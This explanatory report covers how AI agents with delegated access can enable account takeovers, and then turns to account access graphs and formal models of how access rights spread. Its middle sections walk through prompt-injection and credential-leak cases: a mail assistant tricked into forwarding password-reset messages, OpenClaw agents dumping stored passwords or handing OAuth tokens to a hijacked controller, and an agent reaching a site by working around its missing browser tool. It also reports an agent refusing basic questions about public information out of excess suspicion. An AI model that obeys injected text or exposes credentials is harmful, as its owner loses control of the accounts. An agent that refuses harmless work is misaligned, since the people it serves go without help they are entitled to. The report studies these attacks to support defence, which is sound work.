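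The survey results can't fill these gaps either, because Wang and colleagues measured what an intruder could do, not what proportion of intruders try. That proportion probably varies with their aims. Honan's intruders wanted a username and ignored his bank, while EvilTokens' customers wanted payments and might have had no use for his Twitter account.

Any such rate is also hard to apply to AI agents, because people chose the targets in these cases, even where software did much of the work. An agent that serves its owner may have access to the same links but no reason to follow them, unless someone else steers it, as attackers did with Meta's support assistant.

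To calculate a base rate, researchers would need to follow a sample of compromised accounts, including the uneventful ones, for a fixed period. Email providers are best placed to start, because they could count how many hijacked mailboxes received password-reset messages from other services while the intruder had access, including messages the intruder deleted. That would put a rough upper limit on how many intruders used emailed resets to get into other accounts, though it would miss those who used single sign-on or a password they found in an old message.

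## When an AI agent holds the access

The intruders in the Drift and Vercel cases had to steal tokens. An AI agent holds tokens with its owner's approval, so an outsider who can influence the agent may not need to steal anything.

### How an agent differs from an ordinary application

A calendar-syncing program makes the same few requests every day because a programmer wrote them in advance. Its token may allow much more, but the rest goes unused unless someone breaks into the program or changes its code. An agent with the same token chooses its requests during each task, so it may use any part of the access. Google Cloud argues that security designed for static software doesn't suit agents, because it can't detect an agent's purpose and may restrict the agent so much that it's no longer useful. Google Cloud also considers the model's own judgment an inadequate safeguard, because prompt injection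 can compromise it.

An agent may also reach more than a list of its assigned tools suggests, because it may find a way around their limits. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests by the identity company Okta on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. One agent had no browser tool but reached a test website by using another program on the computer.

Agents also read text that strangers wrote, and may act on it. This is a constant problem for agents that browse the web. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats every page such an agent visits as a possible route for an attack.

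Two ordinary programs that each hold one grant normally can't use each other's access. An agent that holds both grants can carry information from one service to the other, which is often what its owner wants. OpenClaw's users have it manage their inboxes, sort sales leads and buy things. It can read and write files, fetch material from the web and, if the owner allows it, run commands. Where OAuth isn't available, OpenClaw can store passwords and keys unencrypted in a settings file that the agent can read.

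An agent that works in its owner's browser may not need a grant, because it can use the sessions already open there. It can then reach every site where the owner is logged in, and any other site that single sign-on opens from those. Its reach grows whenever the owner logs in somewhere new.

Other software on the computer may be able to use the agent's access. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a July 2026 finding by the security firm Manifold Security about Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. Any other extension the user had installed could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. The software around the model never checked that the request came from the user, so this could happen even if the model read the request correctly.

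A separate browser profile protects the owner's sessions only if the agent can't read the owner's profile. In one of Okta's tests, the computer was logged in to a test account on X, but the agent opened its own profile, which wasn't logged in. It then accepted a suggestion to copy the existing session into that profile, but the attempt failed for technical reasons.

### The argument about mailbox agents

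*Agentic Email* discusses a danger that Simon Willison illustrated, in which an outsider gets a mail assistant to hand over its owner's password-reset messages. The argument depends on six premises, and the evidence for them varies.

| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An outsider can put text in front of the assistant | Anyone who knows the address can write to it |
| The outsider can request a password reset | Reset pages have to serve people who aren't logged in |
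| The emailed link or code is enough to open the account | True at 44 of 49 large sites with single-factor login in 2024, and at 6 of 33 with two-factor login |
| The assistant can read the reset message | Any grant that covers the body of messages allows this |
| The assistant can pass on what it reads | Depends on whether it can send mail or use the web |
| The assistant obeys the outsider's text | Developers measure this on other tasks, such as coding and browsing |

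If all six premises hold, the outsider can take over the account without entering the mailbox. The first five are facts about websites and grants, and only the last concerns how the model behaves. Even if the model is easily fooled, an owner can block this takeover by removing the assistant's means of sending anything out.

There is some evidence that the last premise can hold in real products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's workplace assistant, 365 Copilot, that let an attacker extract data through indirect injection without the user doing anything. *Agentic Email* also cites William Peltomäki's account of how easily he created an exploit. Neither example shows how often an assistant would disclose a reset message.

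When *Agentic Email* appeared in February 2026, its author hadn't heard of any major breach caused by a mail agent and said he might be alarmist. The absence of breaches is only weak evidence of safety. Criminals who could trick people into approving full access to a mailbox, as EvilTokens' customers did, had little reason to try attacking through the owner's AI assistant. That could change as more people use these assistants, or as the older tricks stop working.

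### Meta's support assistant

The best-documented account takeovers through an AI agent involved Meta's support assistant for Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026. They didn't involve the victims' mailboxes, and the victims hadn't granted the assistant any access. Techlicious reports that Meta switched it on for every account and that users couldn't opt out. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes Meta's promise that the system could prevent takeovers by detecting suspicious combinations of changes, such as a login from a new place followed by a new password.

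People locked out of Instagram could ask the assistant to email them a reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the takeovers to a bug in a separate piece of code. The system failed to check that the address a person gave matched the one on the account, so it sent reset links to strangers. In Wang and colleagues' notation, an account without two-factor login has the formula X ⇐ P, and the assistant would give anyone who asked a route to P. According to Meta, a new password wasn't enough to enter accounts with two-factor login.

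Before Meta's letter, much of what the public knew came from a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the video showed the assistant linking a new email address to the account and sending a one-time code there, while the attacker appeared to be connecting from near the owner's home town. Meta's letter describes a reset link instead of a code, and doesn't mention a location check or the linking of a new address. The details found only in the video remain allegations. But in both versions, the system sent a way to reset the password to an address the owner had never registered.

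Press reports also conflict about two-factor authentication. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported that attackers could request a password reset even on accounts that had it. This fits Meta's version, because resetting a password doesn't necessarily give access to the account. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, contradicts Meta, writing that changing the email address let the attackers complete two-factor authentication. Meta's version is more likely to be right, because the hackers said their method failed on accounts with two-factor authentication, according to Krebs on Security.

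The number of victims is uncertain. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected, which Whittaker (2026) describes as a minimum in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*. But Meta called its Nebraska count of 37 users an upper bound, because some people who used the tool may have owned the accounts. If Meta counted the national total in the same way, the true number is probably lower than 20,225.

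According to the Maine filing, the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, a little over six weeks later. Tangermann relays a report by the news site 404 Media that, according to messages on Telegram, the flaw dated back several months. Both accounts could be true if the flaw existed for some time before attackers used it widely.

The attackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. They also claimed to have taken short usernames worth more than half a million dollars. Meta said it didn't know what personal information, if any, the attackers had seen. It listed direct messages and "connected accounts and linked services" among what they could have reached, so they may have gotten into some victims' accounts on other services too.

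Meta disabled the assistant on the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required a security check before anyone could use the affected accounts. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery procedures on its other platforms. Whittaker notes that some people reported further takeovers a few days later.

The link here was the agent's own power to recover accounts. An owner could have protected the mailbox, the phone and every identity provider account, and still lost an Instagram account that relied on a password alone. The agent was a confused deputy on a large scale because it could start a reset for any user.

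Stack Overflow argues that a human support worker would have sensed something wrong when a stranger redirected a celebrity's recovery email. Mat Honan's case casts doubt on this, because Apple's support staff issued a temporary password to a caller who couldn't answer the security questions. Volume is a clearer difference between human staff and an AI agent. Honan's attackers had to get past support staff at two companies to reach one man's accounts, while Meta's assistant could make the same mistake thousands of times before anyone at the company noticed.

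Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as open to persuasion as human support staff. If Meta's explanation is right, nobody had to persuade its bot, and even a model that resisted every trick would have sent the same links. Meta has an interest in blaming an ordinary bug instead of its AI. Leaving the ownership check to the model's judgment would have been a worse design, but Meta's explanation still doesn't make the company look much better.

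### What testers got agents to do

In the OpenClaw tests Okta published on 28 April 2026, the most alarming result came from dolphin-mistral 7B, a small model built without the usual restrictions. The testers asked the agent to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business. It put everything from its credential store into the email field, including passwords, API keys and a GitHub token. Nobody had asked for the credentials, and there was no hidden instruction. An agent can therefore give away access by mistake, although few people would choose such a model to manage their accounts.

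Other tests used Anthropic's Claude models and assumed much more access. In one, the owner had given an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 full use of a computer and controlled the agent through the messaging service Telegram. An attacker who had taken over the owner's Telegram account obtained an OAuth token from the agent. With Sonnet 4.5, an attacker obtained a Wi-Fi password from the computer's password store.

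In this setup, whoever controls the Telegram account can give the agent orders and, through it, use everything it has access to. Two-factor login on the owner's other accounts may not help if the agent already has working tokens for them. Resistance to prompt injection may not help either, because the attacker's orders arrive through the channel the agent is supposed to obey.

The Claude models also refused some requests. They often recognised that a line of questions was leading to something harmful, and stayed cautious for the rest of the conversation. One agent acknowledged that it had live credentials but wouldn't write code that would expose them. Another became so suspicious that it refused to answer basic questions about public information. But the refusals weren't reliable: when the testers asked for the refresh token of a test Gmail account, an agent supplied it, then warned that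 this was a security risk and that the owner should revoke the token.

Kirk and Daly report individual episodes, not success rates, so the tests show what can happen but not how often. Okta sells products for managing agents' identities, and the article recommends that kind of product. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a company in that business has little reason to publish the many uneventful runs.

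In July, the security company Varonis (2026) announced that permission to edit one agent in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building customer-service chatbots, could be enough to compromise others. The Hacker News (2026) explains that within each Google Cloud project, all agents containing developers' own code ran in one shared environment, with no real isolation between them. The flaw was in this environment rather than in the model. Someone who could edit one of these agents could read live conversations with the others and make them send messages, such as a request to re-enter a password.

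The attacker needed an edit permission that outsiders don't have, so the realistic threat was a dishonest employee or a stolen developer account. The permission let its holder run code that affected every chatbot sharing the environment, though it appeared to cover only one chatbot's content. A company could have missed this even after checking its own permission lists carefully, because Google ran the environment and customers couldn't inspect it.

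Varonis reported the problem in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Google told Axios that it knew of no compromised customers (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026), and Varonis found no sign of real attacks either. Varonis, like Okta, sells security products, but Google accepted its finding and changed the system. Dialogflow CX had an earlier flaw of this type, which Google fixed in February 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government agency's list of vulnerabilities, describes that flaw, in which another editing permission let a developer of one agent gain access to the wider project.

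Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* comes closer to the full mailbox argument, because the attack began with text from a stranger and ended with control of a separate system. The agent was Google's Gemini CLI, working on a software project on GitHub, where members of the public can file reports. Hidden instructions in one report led to Editor access on a Google Cloud project. Prompt injection alone wasn't enough, and the researchers at Pillar, which sells security for AI systems, also relied on an exposed credentials file and a faulty restriction on the agent's tools.

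### Resistance to prompt injection in 2026

Models became much harder to mislead during 2026. The table gives attack success rates published by Anthropic and OpenAI, as reported by VentureBeat, The Decoder and Cross.

| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Operating a computer's screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
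| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Coding, one attempt by an attacker that adapts | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (later in 2026) | The same Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

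Only the two Gray Swan results can be compared directly, and they show the success rate falling by more than half between two versions of Claude. The coding rates for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 come from different tests, so they don't show that the later model was worse. As VentureBeat points out, results for one model can differ tenfold between settings, so a single figure is little help in assessing an assistant that handles mail, files and web pages.

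The browser result for Opus 5 is the strongest evidence against the last premise of the mailbox argument, but zero successes in 129 scenarios is still consistent with a true rate of about 2%. Anthropic also ran the test in its own software, and another company's assistant may use the same model without the same protections.

Repeated attempts matter for mail because an attacker can easily send many messages. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had been independent, with a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached about 79% after eight attempts. In the test, reaching that level took 200 attempts, which suggests that some situations were much harder to exploit than others and that persistence helped less than it would have with independent attempts.

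An attacker can also spread attempts across many people. If the 2.0% rate for Opus 5 carried over to mail assistants, 15 attempts on each of 1,000 mailboxes would succeed against about 20 of them. That estimate may be too high for password resets, because a cautious model may be more suspicious of a login code than of the material in a general test. But a low rate protects the average owner better than it protects a company with thousands of assistants, where one success may be all the attacker needs.

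Security companies report less reassuring results. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which tests agents on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, found attacks that worked on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it gains from finding them, and model developers gain from publishing low attack success rates. The results don't necessarily conflict, because a benchmark built to find working attacks can find some even when most attempts fail.

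OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Many products therefore also ask the owner to confirm sensitive actions, which can stop an agent that has already accepted a hostile instruction. Manifold Security rated the Claude for Chrome flaw as high severity by default but critical for users who had turned on the "Act without asking" mode, because the agent would then read their mail silently.

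Confirmation works only while people keep it turned on and read what they approve. In Okta's Wi-Fi password test, the computer could have prompted the owner before releasing the password, but the owner had earlier chosen "always allow".

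## Account access graphs

Wang and colleagues' formulas show how login and password resets combine at one website, but an agent's reach depends on many such formulas at once. The mailbox that resets a shop password has its own password and recovery method, and the phone that receives the mailbox's recovery codes has a PIN. *User account access graphs* (2019), by Sven Hammann, Saša Radomirović, Ralf Sasse and David Basin, introduces a way to put all of this into one diagram, the account access graph. The paper presents it as the first formal method for analysing a person's entire setup, including accounts, devices, credentials, keys and documents.

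Formally, the graph is G = (V, E, C), where V is a set of vertices, one for each account, device or credential, E is a set of arrows between vertices, and C is the set of colours the arrows can have. An arrow from a password to an account means that the password helps to open the account. To open an account, a person needs everything at the starting points of all the incoming arrows of any one colour. In the earlier notation, each colour groups items joined by "and", and "or" joins the groups. Cooper (2024), in *PyTac*, a student project at the University of Edinburgh, points out that a colour has meaning only at the vertex where the arrows end. A red arrow into the mailbox is therefore unrelated to a red arrow into the bank account.

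### A phone, text messages and a mailbox

Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I’m Surprised So Much Is Connected*, explain the method with a graph of eight vertices, which has these links:

- The locked phone together with either a fingerprint or a PIN gives access to the unlocked phone.
- The locked phone displays incoming text messages in full, so holding it is enough to read them.
- A password opens the email account, and so does a recovery code sent by text message.
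- The unlocked phone has a mail app that is already logged in. This open session has its own vertex because it may not allow some actions, such as changing the password. Anyone who can log in to the full account can also do everything the session allows.

The set of vertices someone can open starts with those they hold. Each round adds any vertex for which the set already contains everything that one colour requires, and the process stops when a round adds nothing. The table applies this to the example.

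| Held at the start | What it opens |
|---|---|
| Email password | The email account and its open session |
| Text messages | The email account and its open session |
| Locked phone | Text messages, and through them the email account |
| Locked phone and PIN | All of the above and the unlocked phone |
| PIN or fingerprint alone | Nothing |

A thief who picks up this phone can take over the email account without unlocking the phone, because the account can be recovered by text message and the phone shows message previews while locked. Someone who checked only the phone's lock or only the mail provider's recovery options could miss this.

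The analysis can also start from an account and work backwards. An access set is a group of vertices that is enough to open the account and has no unnecessary members. The email account in the example has three access sets besides the account itself, each with one member: the password, the text messages and the locked phone. The locked phone and PIN together don't form an access set, because the locked phone is enough without the PIN.

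### Backdoors and lockouts

Here, an account has a backdoor with respect to a particular attacker if that attacker can get in with the help of at least one recovery method, but couldn't get in using only the primary login methods. The word usually means a hidden way into a system, but here it also covers a recovery page that everyone knows about.

The definition must specify the attacker because attackers differ in what they can steal. Hammann and colleagues used four kinds of attacker in 2022. A text-message attacker can read the owner's text messages without having the phone, for example by persuading the phone company to issue a new SIM card for the number. A password attacker can obtain passwords. A weak-secrets attacker can obtain the answers to security questions and the patterns that unlock some phones. A device-theft attacker can steal devices but knows no secrets.

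The email account in the example has a backdoor for the text-message attacker and another for the device-theft attacker. It has none for the password attacker, who can log in directly. A backdoor exists only when an attacker can get in through recovery but not through the login, so an account with no backdoor for an attacker may still be open to that attacker.

An account can have a backdoor because of the recovery method on another account it is linked to, directly or through other accounts. If a shop accepts only single sign-on and has no reset page, a customer's account there still has a backdoor whenever the identity provider account has one. Mat Honan's Twitter account was exposed this way in 2012 by Apple's weak recovery procedure, two links away.

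The same graph shows how owners can lose access. Tajali (2024), in *Generating Account Access Graphs Using Open-Source Intelligence Data*, restates the 2019 definition of a lockout set, a group of vertices whose loss would leave the owner unable to open the account. In the example, an owner who forgets the email password and loses the phone can't get back into the mailbox, but losing only one of them leaves another way in. Turning off text recovery would remove both backdoors, but forgetting the password would then lock the owner out of the full account. The session on the phone might keep working.

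The 2019 method can also score accounts. An analyst gives each credential or device a score for how hard it is to obtain. An access set's score is the highest score among its members, or their sum, because an intruder needs all of them. The account's score is that of its easiest access set. To look for a backdoor, the analyst calculates the account's score with and without the recovery arrows. If including them lowers the score, the account may have a backdoor. Scores can also be words. In one scheme that Tajali describes, "remote, some" means that a distant attacker with some special skill could compromise the account.

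### Twenty people's accounts

Hammann and colleagues used the method in interviews with 20 people in February and March 2020. The interviewer first asked about each participant's devices, passwords, email accounts, recovery methods and single sign-on, and entered the answers into a program that drew the graph and searched it for backdoors. The interviewer then showed participants their own graphs, with the affected accounts in red, and discussed the weaknesses with them. Each interview took 60 to 90 minutes.

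The graphs had between 30 and 59 vertices. In 14 of the 20, the most central vertex was a device, and in eight of those it was the phone. Eighteen participants used text messages for recovery or as a second factor on at least one account. In the published results for each participant, five people both used texts for recovery and let the full messages appear on a locked phone, which is the combination of settings in the example.

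Seven participants had cycles, in which accounts or other items lead back to one another, and two of them had two cycles each. In five of the nine cycles, each member was enough by itself to open the next, so anyone who got into one could open them all. Three of these five consisted of two email accounts that were each other's recovery address. In the other two, a password manager held the password to a cloud storage account that gave access to the password manager. A cycle can help an owner who has lost one of the passwords get back in, but it makes every member only as safe as the weakest one.

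Some participants had deliberately separated their accounts, mainly to reduce spam and notifications, for example by using one email address for important matters and another for social media. The graphs show that the separation was often incomplete. One participant had separate email accounts for important matters, university and creative interests, but two of the three were in the same cycle.

Many participants hadn't realised how much depended on a few items. One was surprised that "so much is connected", especially to an email account, and another remarked that someone with the phone could access almost everything. According to Hammann and colleagues, all 20 had an incomplete picture of their own setup and so underestimated the importance of their central accounts. Some had reused the password of an email account that gave access to many other accounts.

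Participants generally turned on two-factor login only where a service required it, and they had practical reasons for avoiding it. One moved abroad, could no longer receive texts at the old number and was locked out of two email accounts for 30 days. Another changed phones and needed two months to get back into a gaming account. Several said they usually kept default settings, so Hammann and colleagues recommended that services offer two-factor login as the default when people register.

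The graphs depend on what participants said. The interviewer suggested checking account settings when someone was unsure, but didn't ask anyone to test a password reset. Amft and colleagues found that real recovery procedures often differ from the documented ones, so some of the arrows may be wrong. The interviewer also didn't try to list every account, and asked about reused passwords only after drawing the graph. A reused password should be one vertex with arrows to several accounts, so leaving it out makes the accounts look more separate than they are.

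The participants were 19 to 40 years old, and many were probably students. Twelve had an interest in information security outside their work or studies, which may make them more careful than most people. Hammann and colleagues don't present the results as typical of the population. They report no follow-up, so it is unclear whether seeing the graph led anyone to change a setting.

### Measuring which vertex matters most

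To find the most central vertices, the study scored each one by its appearances in the access sets of all the vertices in the graph. Each appearance in an access set with n members adds 1/n to the score. Every vertex scores at least 1 because it is a one-member access set for itself.

One participant's bank account, for example, required a banking PIN and the unlocked phone. The banking PIN gets 1 point for itself. The account has three access sets that include it: one with the unlocked phone, one with the locked phone and a fingerprint, and one with the locked phone and the phone's PIN. The banking PIN's score is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 2 1/6.

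The score helps find items that need better protection, but its exact value depends on details that have little to do with risk. If the owner of that phone added a third way to unlock it, such as face recognition, the bank account would gain another access set and the banking PIN's score would rise to 2 1/2, even though the bank would depend on the PIN exactly as before. Drawing an account and its open session as two vertices also raises the score of anything that opens both.

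Centrality also ignores what an account is worth and how hard a vertex is to obtain. A bank account counts the same as a forgotten forum account. In one graph, a fingerprint scored highest because it unlocked the participant's phone, tablet and computer, but a fingerprint is useless to a thief who doesn't have one of the devices. The computer and tablet scored almost as high, and a thief could take those more easily.

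### Google and Apple accounts in 2023

Hour-long interviews are too slow for large studies. In *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, Büttner and Gruschka (2024) reduced the task by graphing only one account per response. In January 2023 they surveyed 94 Google users and 91 Apple users online, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Participants listed their devices, logged in and reported their settings, and a program turned their answers into graphs.

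Sixty-eight percent of the Google users had at least one two-factor method turned on, compared with about 6% in a 2015 study. Google had announced in 2021 that it would start enrolling users automatically, the kind of default Hammann and colleagues recommended. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore. A Google account often controls both a mailbox and single sign-on, and it may now be better protected than many of the accounts that depend on it.

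The survey rated passwords and PINs as low security, text codes and authenticator apps as medium, and physical security keys as high. An account that required several items to log in got the rating of the strongest item, and one that offered alternative ways to log in got the rating of the weakest. Most Google accounts were rated low and most Apple accounts medium. Two Apple accounts and no Google accounts were rated high.

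Much of the gap between the companies comes from how Büttner and Gruschka rated recovery email addresses. Four-fifths of the Google users had one. Büttner and Gruschka didn't know how well those mailboxes were protected, so they gave them all the lowest rating. They also left recovery through Apple's customer service out of the graph because it was difficult to model. Honan's intruders had used that route eleven years earlier, so the Apple ratings may be too high.

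A three-level scale can also hide a backdoor. The email account in the first example would be rated low because of its password, and adding recovery by text, which is rated medium, wouldn't change that. Comparing the scores with and without recovery would therefore miss the text-message attacker's new way in. Testing each kind of attacker separately avoids this problem.

To measure lockout risk, Büttner and Gruschka asked how people reach each credential. In their example, an owner can log in with a memorised password and a code from either a tablet or a phone, or can recover the account with the phone alone:

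(Memory ∧ (Tablet ∨ Phone)) ∨ Phone

This simplifies to (Memory ∧ Tablet) ∨ Phone, because the phone is enough without the password. Its score is 2, which means losing any one thing won't lock the owner out but losing two might. A score of 1 means a single loss could lock the owner out.

Seventeen Apple accounts (19%) and ten Google accounts (11%) scored 1. In 26 of these 27 cases, the item that mattered was the person's main phone. The Apple accounts were therefore rated as more secure but were more likely to depend on one device.

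Büttner and Gruschka infer that the phone is also enough to get into these accounts, but a necessary item isn't always sufficient. One of the ten Google accounts required both a memorised password and the phone, so a thief with only the phone couldn't get in, even though the owner would be locked out without it.

### Graphs that change during an attack

The 2019 graph shows what an intruder can open at one moment. It does not show how an intruder who gets in can then change the password, remove the owner's devices or add a new recovery address. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues, 2024) extends the model to include such changes.

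In the new version, the graph is a triple (V, E, A). V is again the set of vertices, and E is the set of arrows, which now have labels such as "PIN" or "face" instead of colours. A is new and records who currently has access to each vertex. *Graph-Driven Security* (Walker, 2023) gives the example of a thief who has a locked phone and knows its PIN but can't imitate the owner's face. The thief has access to the locked phone and the PIN, and could gain access to the unlocked phone through the arrows labelled "PIN" but not through those labelled "face". The model separates the access someone has from the access they could gain, which makes it possible to trace an intrusion one step at a time.

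Each step is an operation on the graph. A party can gain or lose access to a vertex, or discover a credential. Someone who already has access to an account can delete the account, or add or remove a way into it. Arnaboldi and colleagues call a short program made of these operations a tactic. A tactic can run steps in order, try an alternative if a step fails, and check whether a condition holds. Owners can use tactics too, to test whether a plan for regaining an account would work.

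Arnaboldi and colleagues applied the method to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report about thieves who watched people enter their iPhone PINs and then stole the phones. They could then lock owners out of their Apple accounts and reach their bank accounts. The newspaper suggested that the same could happen on Android. The University of Birmingham's *Researchers unveil new way to counter mobile phone ‘account takeover’ attacks* reports that the Google account stayed safe on all four Android devices the researchers examined, but the manufacturer accounts on the Samsung and Xiaomi devices were vulnerable in the same way as Apple's. The analysis suggested that Apple should ask for the previous password as well as the PIN, and Apple later introduced a protection of its own.

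Phone owners can also break some of these links themselves. An appendix to *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* notes that Android lets people lock individual apps with a separate code, so a thief who knows only the phone's PIN can't open them.

A change that a static graph cannot represent can also undo a protection that looks sound in that graph. Hiding message previews keeps a thief from reading texts on the locked phone, but the thief may be able to move the SIM card to another phone and receive them there.

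When the researchers modelled their own accounts, one found that sharing an iCloud account with his wife had weakened his security. His settings were as strong as he could make them, but hers offered another way in. A graph of one person's accounts may therefore need to include part of someone else's.

Cooper found that the extended language's published rules don't match its own iPhone example. Under the formal rules, a tactic gives no result if its first alternative contains an operation that can't be carried out. In the example, this counts as a failure, and the tactic tries the second alternative. Two programs based on the paper could therefore give different answers about whether an attack works.

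### What a graph of an agent would need

The work on account access graphs described here covers device owners, intruders and, in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* (Radomirović, 2025), organisations. None of it models an AI agent. Parts of the method would carry over, but an agent with delegated access raises some problems that the existing graphs don't handle.

An agent often has only some of the rights that come with an account. The graphs already distinguish a full email account from an open session that can't change the password. In one participant's graph, an open session in one mailbox was enough to recover another email account. A graph of a mail assistant could have separate vertices for reading, sending and changing filters, with the arrows for password resets starting from the reading vertex. A second arrow of the same colour could represent the web access that an agent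 needs to use a reset link, so that an assistant limited to reading mail wouldn't appear to control every account that can be reset through the mailbox.

Token expiry is harder to represent because neither version of the graph tracks time. The version with state can record that a party has lost access, so it could treat expiry as an event, but it can't show that an agent must act before the token expires. Büttner and Gruschka add that the graphs can't represent risk-based login checks. An agent that logs in from a data centre might trigger such a check where its owner wouldn't, and a static graph would then overstate the agent's reach.

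The graph with state could include the agent as a separate party alongside the owner and an attacker, and Cooper's program allows any number of parties. But in the model, each party uses its own access for its own purposes. Prompt injection, which works only some of the time, lets an attacker use the agent's access without holding it. Drawing it as an arrow that always works would show only the worst case.

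A more basic difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of the accounts. Hammann and colleagues needed an hour or more with each person and still left some accounts out. Radomirović describes each person's set of accounts as constantly evolving, partly because companies add and remove login and recovery methods, so even a complete graph would go out of date. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs* (2021), a master's thesis at ETH Zurich, proposes building the graph from a person's email archive and the data exports that privacy laws require companies to provide. This should find accounts the owner has forgotten, if some trace of them remains. Any account it misses would make the agent's reach look smaller than it is.

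## Computing how rights can spread

The original account access graph has a fixed set of accounts and arrows. In a real system both keep changing, because users create files, give each other access and take it away. An agent may also open accounts, obtain credentials and start other agents. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied whether a program can predict from the rules for such changes where a given right might end up.

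### The safety question

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked how rights can spread in an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects are also objects, so they have columns too. The cell P[s, o] lists the rights that subject s has over object o.

Commands change the matrix. Each command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they all are, carries out a fixed list of operations. There are six kinds of operation: entering a right in a cell, deleting a right from a cell, creating a subject, creating an object, destroying a subject, and destroying an object. One command in the paper lets a file's owner share it by adding "read" to P[friend, file] if P[owner, file] contains "own".

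In the paper's example, a subject called Sam creates two files, Code and Data. He then lets Joe execute the first and read the second, which gives this matrix:

| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | – | – | own | own |
| Joe | – | – | execute | read |

A command leaks a right if it enters the right in a cell that didn't contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Sam's gift to Joe is a leak by this definition, although there's nothing wrong with it. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest first deleting the owner from the matrix, along with anyone else the owner trusts not to pass the right on. The test then shows whether the remaining subjects could spread the right by themselves.

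The definition of a leak also covers temporary access. One command in the paper lets a subject read a file through another subject by entering the read right and immediately deleting it. The command leaves the matrix unchanged but still counts as a leak, because a real program would copy the data before deleting the right.

A shop's reset page could be a command of this kind. It would check whether the requester can read the owner's mailbox and, if so, add control of the shop account to the requester's row. The analysis works only if the list includes that command.

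### Why no general method exists

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. They showed that a protection system can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a current state that helps determine its next move. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter a given final state.

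The imitation works as follows:

- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another such right, which belongs to the subject where the head is.
- Each move becomes a command that tests for the current state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones.
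- If the head moves beyond the tape used so far, the command also creates a new subject.

At most one command can run at each step, so the matrix follows the machine exactly. The right that represents the final state appears only if the machine enters that state. An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore also decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. The same method produces a single protection system for which no algorithm can decide safety for every starting matrix.

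The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Miller writes in *Robust Composition* (2006) that it shows designing rules with this problem is "depressingly easy", and he complains that people often misread it as saying that the calculation is never possible. The table lists some restrictions and whether they make the question decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always answer it. The first two results come from the 1976 paper, and the others come from later work that Bishop summarises in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*.

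| Restriction | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes |
| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but the calculation may be very slow |
| No command deletes or destroys anything | No |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each tests for at most two rights | No |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each tests for only one right | Yes |
| New subjects never have more rights than their creators, and types of subject can't create each other in a circle | Yes, in a model with a limited set of operations |

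The first restriction is too strict for practical use, because creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found and corrected a mistake in the 1976 proof of how hard this case is to compute. The second case is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Every known method may take impractically long on large examples.

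Rules that test for two rights are common: any login that requires both a password and a code is an example. Account access graphs with such rules are still easy to search because the number of accounts is fixed and the search only adds access, so it has to stop. Once an agent can create accounts or other agents, that number is no longer fixed.

### The take-grant model

Researchers responded to the 1976 result by looking for a set of rules that was useful but easier to analyse. The best known is the take-grant model. It represents a system as a graph whose arrows carry rights, including "read", "write", "take" and "grant". Subjects can act, while objects are passive. There are four rules:

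- **Take:** if a subject has the take right over something, it can copy any right that thing has.
- **Grant:** if a subject has the grant right over something, it can give that thing any right the subject has.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights.

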